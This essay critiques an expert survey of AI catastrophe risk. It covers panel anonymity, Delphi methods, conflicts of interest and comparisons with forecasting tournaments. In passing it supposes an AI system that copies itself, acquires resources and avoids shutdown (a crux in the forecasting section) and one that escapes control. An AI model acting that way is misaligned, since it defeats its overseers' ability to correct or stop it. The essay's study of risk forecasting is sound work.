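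Readers of an open letter often have to rely on the named signatories to vouch for the anonymous ones. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns about risk. Seven gave their names, and the other six are listed only as anonymous current or former OpenAI employees. The seven staked their reputations on the letter, so they had good reason to make sure that the six were genuine, but readers can't confirm that from the labels alone.

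A work email is a more direct check. The organiser sends a link to a company address, and only someone with access to that mailbox can open it. This proves a connection to the employer but not the person's role, since a receptionist and a chief scientist have the same domain. Some universities let former students keep their addresses, so a university address doesn't prove that someone works there. The method also can't verify former employees who have lost access to their mailbox, and it may expose current ones, because the employer can often see who received the message.

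An email check ties proof of membership to identity, but cryptography can separate them. In the early 1980s, David Chaum invented the blind signature, which works a little like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Suppose a university wants to certify that a panellist is on its staff without being able to recognise her survey answers later. It publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power e, and then raising the result to the power d, gives back the original number, where each result is the remainder after division by N.

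1. The panellist picks a random token m and a second random number r. She sends the university m · rᵉ, which hides m.
2. The university checks her staff card and raises what she sent to the power d. The result is (m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r.
3. She divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, the university's signature on her token.
4. She submits m and mᵈ with her survey. The researchers raise mᵈ to the power e and get m back, so they know that the university signed it.

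The university never saw m, so it can't connect the token to her even if the researchers publish it. The researchers know that a member of staff answered, but not which one. If the university signs only one token per person, nobody can vote twice. (Real systems add a step that stops people from forging new signatures out of old ones.)

This scheme needs the employer's cooperation, and a company may refuse to help with a survey about its own dangers. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman's *How to Leak a Secret* (2001) describes a "ring signature" that removes this obstacle. A person signs a message using her own secret key and her colleagues' public keys, without asking them. Anyone can then verify that someone in the group signed it, but not who. The colleagues must already have public keys, and the group must be large enough to conceal the signer. The nine MIT–Queensland panellists who reported working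 at frontier AI companies would be much harder to identify in a ring of several hundred employees than in a ring of nine.

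## What does anonymity do to expert judgement?

Even when every panellist is genuine, hiding who gave which answer can change what people say and what readers can do with it. "Anonymous" can mean several things, depending on who is unable to connect a person with an answer:

| Who can't make the connection | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Other panellists | Nobody defers to a famous name | Nobody can give extra weight to a comment from someone with direct experience |
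| The researchers | Answers stay secret even if the team's files leak | The team can't easily check credentials or follow one person from round to round |
| The public, which doesn't know who took part | Employers and critics can't identify panellists | Readers can't look up anyone's qualifications or interests |
| The public, which knows who took part but not who said what | Readers can check who was on the panel | Readers can't ask anyone to defend a particular answer |

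The MIT–Queensland study mostly fits the last row, because the paper lists many panellists by name but doesn't attribute any rating or quotation to a particular panellist. Some panellists chose to stay unnamed. The first row also applies, because the comments circulated without names.

Saeri and colleagues say they collected all contributions anonymously. But the later questionnaires came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, so the team, or at least its software, must have been able to track people from round to round. The supplement also mentions "individual expert identifiers". Whether the experts stayed anonymous to the researchers therefore seems to have depended on how carefully the team handled the files.

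Publishing the names also makes it easier to guess who said what. Only two panellists gave their region as Africa and three as Latin America or the Caribbean, so a table of ratings by region would nearly identify them. Some comments contain clues too. One panellist justified a rating by mentioning "my research in AI fairness and safety", and a reader could use the author list to narrow down who wrote it.

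### Why organisers hide names

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, argue that private answers reduce pressure from dominant individuals and the majority, so panellists can judge an idea on its merits. In a meeting, a doctoral student may not want to tell a Turing Award winner that he has misjudged the risk from bioweapons. Private answers also let panellists change their minds without losing face. A professor who has told a room that catastrophe is 60% likely may find it embarrassing to say 20% an hour later, even if someone has just given her a good reason.

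Some comments in the MIT–Queensland study were blunt. One panellist dismissed other experts' claims about the origins of bias as "a mere hand-waving argument". Such criticism is harder to write to a named colleague who may review one's grant application.

Anonymity matters most for people whose employers have a stake in the answer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Anyone who had signed would have been unlikely to answer frankly in a survey that printed names beside ratings. OpenAI later released former employees from these terms.

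Economic forecasts provide some evidence that people answer differently when their names are published. The economist Owen Lamont studied forecasts that BusinessWeek printed with the forecasters' names, and found that people made more extreme and less accurate predictions as they became older and better established. He attributed this to reputation, since a well-known forecaster risks less by standing out. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia looked for the same pattern in a survey that doesn't reveal who made which forecast, and didn't find it. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison isn't an experiment, but it suggests that publishing forecasters' names can distort their forecasts as well as make them more careful.

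### Who answers for a careless estimate?

Sackman made the best-known case against anonymity in *Delphi Critique* (1975), a book that grew out of his RAND report of the year before. In the report, he called the anonymous arrangement "circular buck-passing". The director attributes the results to the group, each panellist can blame nameless others for any finding he dislikes, and the customer who paid for the study can deny any involvement, so nobody's reputation suffers if the forecast is badly wrong.

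Sackman's second complaint was that anonymity protects vested interests. People who work in a field usually want it to look important, so they tend to predict that big developments will come early and matter a lot. He didn't suspect them of coordinating this. His example was a 1973 Delphi study of multinational computer systems, whose organisers admitted that their 56 eminent panellists were probably biased towards promoting the subject. Sackman thought organisers should have to show that their panel isn't a narrow circle, and suggested putting the same questions to groups with opposing interests.

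A third cost is that readers can't build up a record of each panellist's answers. If answers aren't linked between surveys, readers can't tell when a panellist gives catastrophe a 60% chance in one survey and 5% in the next, or has been consistently wrong for ten years.

Sackman also argued that Delphi discourages open argument and produces false agreement. He cited a study in which seven panellists tried to predict the 1952 US presidential election. After four rounds they converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost 39 of the 48 states to Dwight Eisenhower. One failure with seven people is weak evidence about the method's average accuracy, but it shows that a panel can converge on a wrong answer.

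Peter OBrien, an education researcher at Flinders University, recounts that Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and that a journal devoted an issue to replies. Another writer, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but couldn't be dismissed entirely, because RAND had given them some credence by publishing them. Anonymous feedback is meant to prevent reputation from influencing how people judge an argument in this way.

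### Do anonymous groups judge better?

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups beat "statistical" groups, whose members answer alone and never communicate, in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. (The 2001 chapter counts only one tie.)

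The 12–2 result is the stronger of the two. If Delphi were no better than simple averaging, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time, and at least five of six about 11% of the time. Both calculations assume that the studies are independent and that researchers didn't leave failures unpublished.

But the 12–2 result shows whether extra rounds and feedback help, not whether anonymity does, because members of a statistical group don't know who gave which answer either. Only the weaker 5–1 result compares anonymous participants with identified ones, and discussion groups differ from Delphi groups in other ways. They talk face to face, and they often have to settle on one answer instead of averaging several.

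The nominal group technique is a better comparison. Its members discuss their estimates in person, knowing who said what, and then write down their final answers alone. Of the six studies Rowe and Wright cite, two found this method more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference and one found Delphi more accurate. Keeping final answers private may therefore matter more than hiding who made which argument. If so, organisers could let panellists debate openly, as SaferAI's ransomware experts did between rounds, without losing much accuracy.

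All of this evidence is thin. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, notes that there are few validation studies and that they often omit relevant conditions. Many of the studies asked students almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter a great deal. In a 1971 experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate from round to round on questions in their own field, but less accurate on questions outside it. It isn't clear that experts in any field have the knowledge to answer questions about AI catastrophe.

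### Feedback can produce agreement without accuracy

Suppose (the figures are invented) that five panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 38%. The average is 15%. After seeing it, everyone moves halfway towards it:

| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five panellists | 2, 5, 10, 20, 38% | 8.5, 10, 12.5, 17.5, 26.5% |
| Range | 36 points | 18 points |
| Average | 15% | 15% |

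The panel now seems to agree twice as closely, but its average is as accurate as before. Feedback improves the average only if people move by different amounts. If the panellist at 5% keeps that estimate while the others move halfway, the new average is 14%. If the panellist at 38% does so instead, it is 17.3%. In effect, feedback gives extra weight to people who don't change their estimates, which helps if they know more than the others and hurts if they are merely stubborn.

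Experiments differ on whether seeing other people's answers makes a group more accurate. In 2011 the sociologist Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times each. When students could see other people's answers, their estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve significantly. In 2017 Joshua Becker and two colleagues found that groups did become more accurate in online networks where everyone had equal influence, because participants who started out more accurate revised their answers less.

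The feedback panellists see between rounds also affects their accuracy. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared panels that received averages, written reasons or no feedback. Accuracy improved most in the panels that received reasons. Panellists who read reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. Panellists in the other two groups made larger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate. In some other experiments, averages alone failed to improve accuracy or even reduced it.

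Saeri and colleagues sent both histograms and written comments, as Rowe and Wright recommend. But Rowe and Wright also suggest panels of 5 to 20 people, partly because large groups risk irrelevant arguments and too much information. The MIT–Queensland study had more than 20 panellists for every risk, so busy panellists may have relied more on the histogram than on the reasons. To test this, researchers could show the histogram to a random half of the panel and see whether the other half changes its judgements less.

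### When does having to justify an answer help?

Sackman assumed that people would think harder if they had to answer for their estimates. Research on accountability suggests that this is only sometimes true. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their views to others. People who knew what their audience believed tended to shift towards it. People who had already committed to an answer when they learned they would have to justify it tended to defend it. Accountability also made some errors worse, because people who wanted to seem thorough gave weight to irrelevant information.

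Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about people's reasoning than their conclusions.

Printing every AI expert's ratings in a newspaper would fail most of these conditions. Employees of AI companies and researchers at institutes that campaign against AI risk know roughly what their employers would like to read, and many readers would care only whether a rating was high or low. A private interview with two well-informed reviewers who kept their own opinions to themselves would come much closer to meeting the conditions, and the expert could remain anonymous to everyone else. The MIT–Queensland study required much less of its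 panellists, who didn't have to give any reasons in the first round.

In 1993 the US central bank agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, with names, after five years. The political economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman afterwards. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse the transcripts and found that newer members conformed more but also prepared better. They judged that the gain from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. Sackman and the defenders of anonymity were therefore each right about part of the effect. The balance may differ for AI, where some panellists risk more than embarrassment if they are named.

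Accountability for results can also help when the results arrive soon enough. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues published an experiment in 2017 with more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament. They told some forecasters they would be judged on accuracy, some on their reasoning, and some on both. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest, and those judged on accuracy beat those judged on reasoning. Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of a forecast of catastrophe by 2030, so for now AI panellists can be accountable mainly for their reasoning.

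### Does averaging cancel private interests?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some authors who served as panellists "may hold positions in organizations with commercial or policy interests". They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them "only in aggregate" limits the influence of individual interests. (The supplement also prints individual comments, so the description isn't quite accurate.)

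A lone panellist with an interest in exaggerating the risk would have little effect on the result. The average for dangerous capabilities came from 120 people, so one who exaggerated the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points would raise the average by only half a point. But if 40 of the 120 had a similar interest and each exaggerated by 15 points, the average would rise by five. Adding more people doesn't help if the same proportion of them are biased. With 1,200 panellists, 400 of them exaggerating by 15 points, the average would still be five points too high.

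Anonymity weakens a panellist's motive to please her employer or look bold, because nobody can trace her answer to her. But she may still want to influence the published result. Someone who sells safety services benefits if the panel's average is high, and someone whose company fears regulation benefits if it is low, whether or not their names appear beside their ratings. Anonymity can also make it safer to exaggerate, because no colleague will ask the panellist to explain her rating.

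Some people on the author list have a financial interest in how severe AI risks appear. Five work at companies that sell software for AI governance or compliance, and one works at a company that insures AI risks. They may well have joined these companies because they were already worried about AI, and nothing suggests that they answered dishonestly. Researchers whose grants depend on AI being dangerous have a similar interest, while employees of AI developers have the opposite one. Readers can't tell whether these affiliations affected the answers, because the answers aren't linked to names.

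The researchers could check whether panellists' interests bias their ratings without identifying anyone. They could ask each panellist how she would gain or lose if people took AI risks more seriously, group the panellists by their answers, and publish the average ratings for each group of at least ten people. A difference between groups wouldn't prove bias, since the groups may also know different things, but similar averages would be reassuring.

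### What other fields disclose

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed one of the main methods of expert elicitation, argued in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* that scientific use of expert judgement must be open to review. Competent reviewers must be able to inspect all the data, including the experts' names and assessments, and reproduce the results. The data don't all have to be public. Studies that follow his method usually list the experts by name and print each person's answers under a number, while the organisers keep the key matching names to numbers and can show it to reviewers.

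The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food risks, recommends a similar compromise in its 2014 guidance on expert elicitation. Reports should name the experts without attributing individual judgements to them. The authority also publishes declarations of interests for the scientists on its permanent panels, so readers can check whether someone who assessed a pesticide has worked for its manufacturer.

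Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration have traditionally had much less privacy. When one of its committees votes on a drug, the members vote at the same moment, so nobody can copy a respected colleague even though the votes are not anonymous. Each member then states her vote and reasons for the public record. This procedure suits a committee of perhaps a dozen people screened for conflicts of interest, but it might drive away AI company staff whose employers could punish them.

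The MIT–Queensland study comes closest to the European model, but it let panellists stay unnamed and doesn't list individual interests. The five core researchers declare that they have none, while the other 183 authors share a general statement that some of them "may" have interests. Medical journals normally ask every author for a separate declaration. The researchers could ask every panellist for one and let an outside reviewer see the names of those who wish to stay unnamed, which would address both problems without linking anyone to a rating.

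### Track records without public names

A stable pseudonym is a code that stays with one person from survey to survey. The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters has used such codes for decades. Its reports list many of the forecasters by name, though some prefer to stay anonymous, and the public data identify each forecast only by its forecaster's number. Anyone can therefore check how accurate forecaster 40 has been on inflation without knowing who that is.

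An AI panel could work the same way. Suppose that over three years panellist 117 answers 40 questions whose answers soon become known, such as whether AI-related fraud reports will pass a certain number by December. Her average Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the whole panel. When she then gives catastrophe a 40% chance, readers know that she has been more accurate than her peers on shorter-range questions. They still have to judge how far that accuracy carries over to catastrophes, but they have more evidence than they would if her answer weren't linked to her record.

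The organisers must make sure that nobody has more than one code. If someone with 20 codes answered ten yes-or-no questions under each by tossing a coin, the chance of getting eight or more right under at least one code would be about two in three. She could then present that code as an expert's and abandon the rest. Abandoning a bad record and starting again under a new code causes the same problem on a smaller scale. The organisers can prevent both by issuing one code per verified person, for example with the blind signatures described earlier.

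Pseudonyms can also fail to keep panellists anonymous. There are 735,471 ways to choose eight risks out of 24, so the list of risks a panellist rated can single her out. If she mentions the list in a talk, anyone with the data could find her ratings and everything else she has answered under the same pseudonym. Organisers can reduce this danger by publishing the scores for each pseudonym but not the individual answers, or by giving the detailed file only to researchers who promise not to identify anyone.

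The organisers could also ask each panellist at the start whether they may publish her name beside her answers after 2030, when the forecasts come due. Panellists would have to decide before seeing the results, because otherwise they would mostly claim the good forecasts. A five-year delay didn't stop the central bankers from becoming more cautious in 1993, so the panellists with the most to lose would probably still refuse.

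## How do these judgements compare with formal forecasts?

Nobody will be able to grade the MIT–Queensland panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in 2030, but other projects ask gradable questions about AI harm. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Philip Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public questions with specific dates. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's wave of May and June 2026, and the table compares a question from that wave with a survey item.

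| | MIT–Queensland item on weapons & cyberattacks | Panel question on cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Harm at the worst of five levels, in any of ten areas | Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI |
| Deadline | Late 2030 | The years 2026, 2028 and 2031 |
| Who decides what happened | Nobody | The FBI, in its yearly figures |
| Scoring | None | Anyone can compare the forecast with the FBI's figure |
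| Incentive | Possible co-authorship, whatever the answer | A record of who was accurate |

The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. Even these forecasts are hard to grade, because each expert gave different numbers for slow and rapid progress, and nobody can be sure until 2030 which of the two forecasts for 2026 applies.

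### Rewriting a severity rating as a forecast

MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* notes that panellists had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm. A gradable version has to pick one of them. For financial losses from cyberattacks, it might read:

> Will a single cyberattack cause at least $100 billion in losses worldwide (in 2026 US dollars) between 1 January 2027 and 30 June 2030? The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2030, a US, British or EU government agency publishes an estimate at or above that amount and states that an AI system planned or carried out a substantial part of the attack. Attacks by one group through the same software flaw within 30 days count as a single attack. If agencies publish different estimates, the median counts.

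Forecasters no longer have to guess whether to add up losses over five years, or whether an attack counts if the attacker used a chatbot only to correct spelling. The six months between the two dates give investigators time to publish.

The precise wording makes the question narrower than the original item. If an AI system did most of the work in a $100 billion attack but no agency could prove it, the answer would be no, so a careful forecaster would give a "yes" answer a lower probability than the attack itself. The question also does not cover deaths or bioweapons. To cover the original item, researchers would need a question for each type of harm and another on whether at least one of them will happen.

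Less tangible harms are harder to define, but it can be done. For democracy, the expert panel used the Economist Intelligence Unit's yearly index, which classes China and Russia as the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. The index may misclassify a country, but anyone can look up the classification.

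A precise question can still exclude events that people care about. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by Anthropic, a leading AI company. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

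Some formal forecasting questions also depend on opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, exists. Its expert panel has asked members to predict how panellists will later judge AI progress. Predictions of what experts will say are easily confused with predictions of what will happen. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that it had misreported how one such panel question was framed, and the institute corrected the error.

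### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament is the most thorough attempt so far to apply forecasting methods to AI catastrophe. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They answered 59 questions, or 172 counting each part separately. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of experts or superforecasters, and the organisers later brought the two groups together. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

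The organisers couldn't reward anyone for being right about extinction in 2100, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

These are the median estimates for events by 2100:

| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
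| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Most of the AI figures come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the tournament). The experts' 12% appears in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, and the estimates for all causes are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

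Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at "roughly" 3%. That was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high, so the sentence presents one side of a disagreement as the view of the whole tournament. The mistake doesn't help the paper's case, because the figure is meant to illustrate a grave risk that people consider unlikely, and 0.38% would have done that better.

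The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, but people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. The difference between a 12% forecast and a 2% forecast may therefore partly reflect a general outlook on the world, or a habit of using larger numbers, rather than knowledge of AI. The MIT–Queensland ballots are public, so someone could check whether panellists who rated catastrophe likely for one risk also did so for their other risks.

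Selection may also explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

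Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, separate from the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of a percentage. Tournament participants were probably less susceptible, because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities, but nobody tested them both ways. The MIT–Queensland ballot had a similar bias, because a panellist who spread her 100 points in whole numbers couldn't express a probability between zero and 1%, the range that contains nearly all the tournament's estimates for 2030.

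Although the superforecasters gave low estimates, both groups still considered AI a priority for additional money and researchers. The difference between a 0.38% and a 3% chance matters less to a government deciding whether to pay for basic precautions than to one deciding whether to halt development.

### Why neither side persuaded the other

Few participants changed their minds after four months of discussion, despite prizes for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing clues methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation.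 It also fits the simpler explanation that these participants expect dangerous AI to arrive later.

The format may have contributed. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants complained that they had to argue in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by the time they came.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a more intensive version in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were very concerned about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and debating, partly by video. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours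 on the project, and the concerned participants a median of 31.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The 20% also doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants.

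Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The two sides also had broadly similar expectations for the next few years. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, to 21.5 points.

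A sceptic remains sceptical even after a fairly informative crux is resolved. In an example from the report, someone puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 1% and gives the crux event a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate rises to 3.4% if the event happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't.

The two groups disagreed mostly about the speed of change and how to reason. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or widespread misery within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

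The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no fact about AI by 2030 can show which is right. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views.

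The MIT–Queensland panellists exchanged written comments over three rounds and had far less contact with each other than these 22 people did. If their disagreements have the same causes, the rounds were unlikely to resolve them.

### Do the figures agree "within an order of magnitude"?

Saeri and colleagues write that their panel's judgements were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". They cite one question on Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts, about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, but don't give the probability that users assigned to it. In a footnote they add that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, 0.01–0.35% by 2030, for a stricter definition of catastrophe.

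Metaculus's threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the study's and its threshold for money is twice as high, so the two probabilities could match by accident. "Within an order of magnitude" is also an easy test to pass, since any forecast from about 2% to 100% would qualify for an estimate of 21.5%.

The table puts the available estimates side by side. The MIT–Queensland figures are averages and the rest are medians.

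| Source of the estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT–Queensland, dangerous capabilities, business as usual | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| The same, with pragmatic mitigations | The same | Late 2030 | 12% |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses | Not stated in the paper | Not stated in the paper |
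| Expert panel, 2026 | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% (experts), 18% (superforecasters) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid (experts) |
| Tournament, 2022 | The same | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |

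The 2031 figures are calculated from the forecasts for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050. A 62% chance by 2050 therefore implies about a 16% chance by 2031. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but this is the closest comparison available.

The two surveys agree less than their similar figures suggest. Weighting the MIT–Queensland scenarios equally gives about 17%, and the expert panel's figure is 16%. But the expert panel's event requires only 50 deaths and covers every way AI could cause them, whereas the 17% is for one of 24 risks. Any single disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage would count in both surveys, so if the two panels agreed, the expert panel's probability should be clearly higher.

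The MIT–Queensland panel may be more worried, or it may have given many of its points to harms that the other question excludes, such as a collapse of democracy or losses that build up over five years. The expert panel's forecasts of reported cybercrime losses add up to more than $100 billion by 2030, but the experts see only a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 alone will reach $93 billion, even if AI progress is rapid.

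Using averages instead of medians also raises the MIT–Queensland figures, because a few very high answers pull an average up. In an extreme example from the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one of them answered 21.9% in the first stage. That answer alone would have lifted the average of 80 people to at least 0.27%, more than 2,000 times the median. Saeri and colleagues could easily remove this difference by publishing their medians next to their averages.

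The claim fails by a wide margin against the tournament's figures. The study's 21.5% is about 60 times the 0.35% at the top of the tournament's range and more than 2,000 times the 0.01% at the bottom, which is the superforecasters' median. Saeri and colleagues rightly point out that the tournament required about 800 million deaths instead of one million. How much this matters depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that, among wars between states, those with 100 times as many deaths are roughly ten times as rare. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, a million-death disaster would be about 28 times as likely as one with 800 million deaths, and the tournament's range would become 0.3–10%.

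Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow the pattern of wars. An AI system that escaped control might kill either very few people or nearly everyone, in which case the lower threshold would add little to the probability. Still, the rough calculation suggests that different definitions could explain most of the gap with the top of the range, but not the gap with the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues could more safely claim that their figures resemble forecasts of much smaller disasters, and that no platform has yet forecast disasters of the size in their study.

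### Who has been more accurate so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile of participants.

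On AI, however, the experts were clearly better. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
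| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the other group did. The four results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models produced all of them. The evidence therefore favours the experts by somewhere between the ratio for a single question and about 65 to 1, which is the product of the four ratios and would be the right figure if the results were independent.

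Climate technology progressed more slowly than either group expected, and the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress in their own subject.

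More recent forecasts by AI experts have also been too cautious. In 2026 the institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

These errors don't translate directly into estimates of catastrophe, because people who expect slow progress don't always expect little harm. An AI that wins mathematics medals might be easy to control. But the experts do link progress to harm. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress until 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. On these figures, someone who considers only these two scenarios and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% should raise her estimate from 3.6% to 6%. Even if she were certain of rapid progress,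 her estimate would rise only to 10%.

The same holds for the superforecasters in the tournament, whose estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or a comparably transformative AI would arrive by 2070. A fourfold increase would close only part of the eightfold gap between them and the experts. So the superforecasters' record on AI benchmarks is a good reason to raise their risk estimates, but not to replace them with the experts'.

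The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so we can infer almost nothing from their accuracy about whose long-term estimates are right. Neither people who dismiss AI risk nor people who fear it can use this evidence to claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so their record doesn't show that they could predict a catastrophe.

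### Why 2030 will settle little

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock foresaw some of these difficulties before the tournament began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes forecasting tournaments as badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Simple arithmetic shows that waiting until 2030 won't remove the problem.

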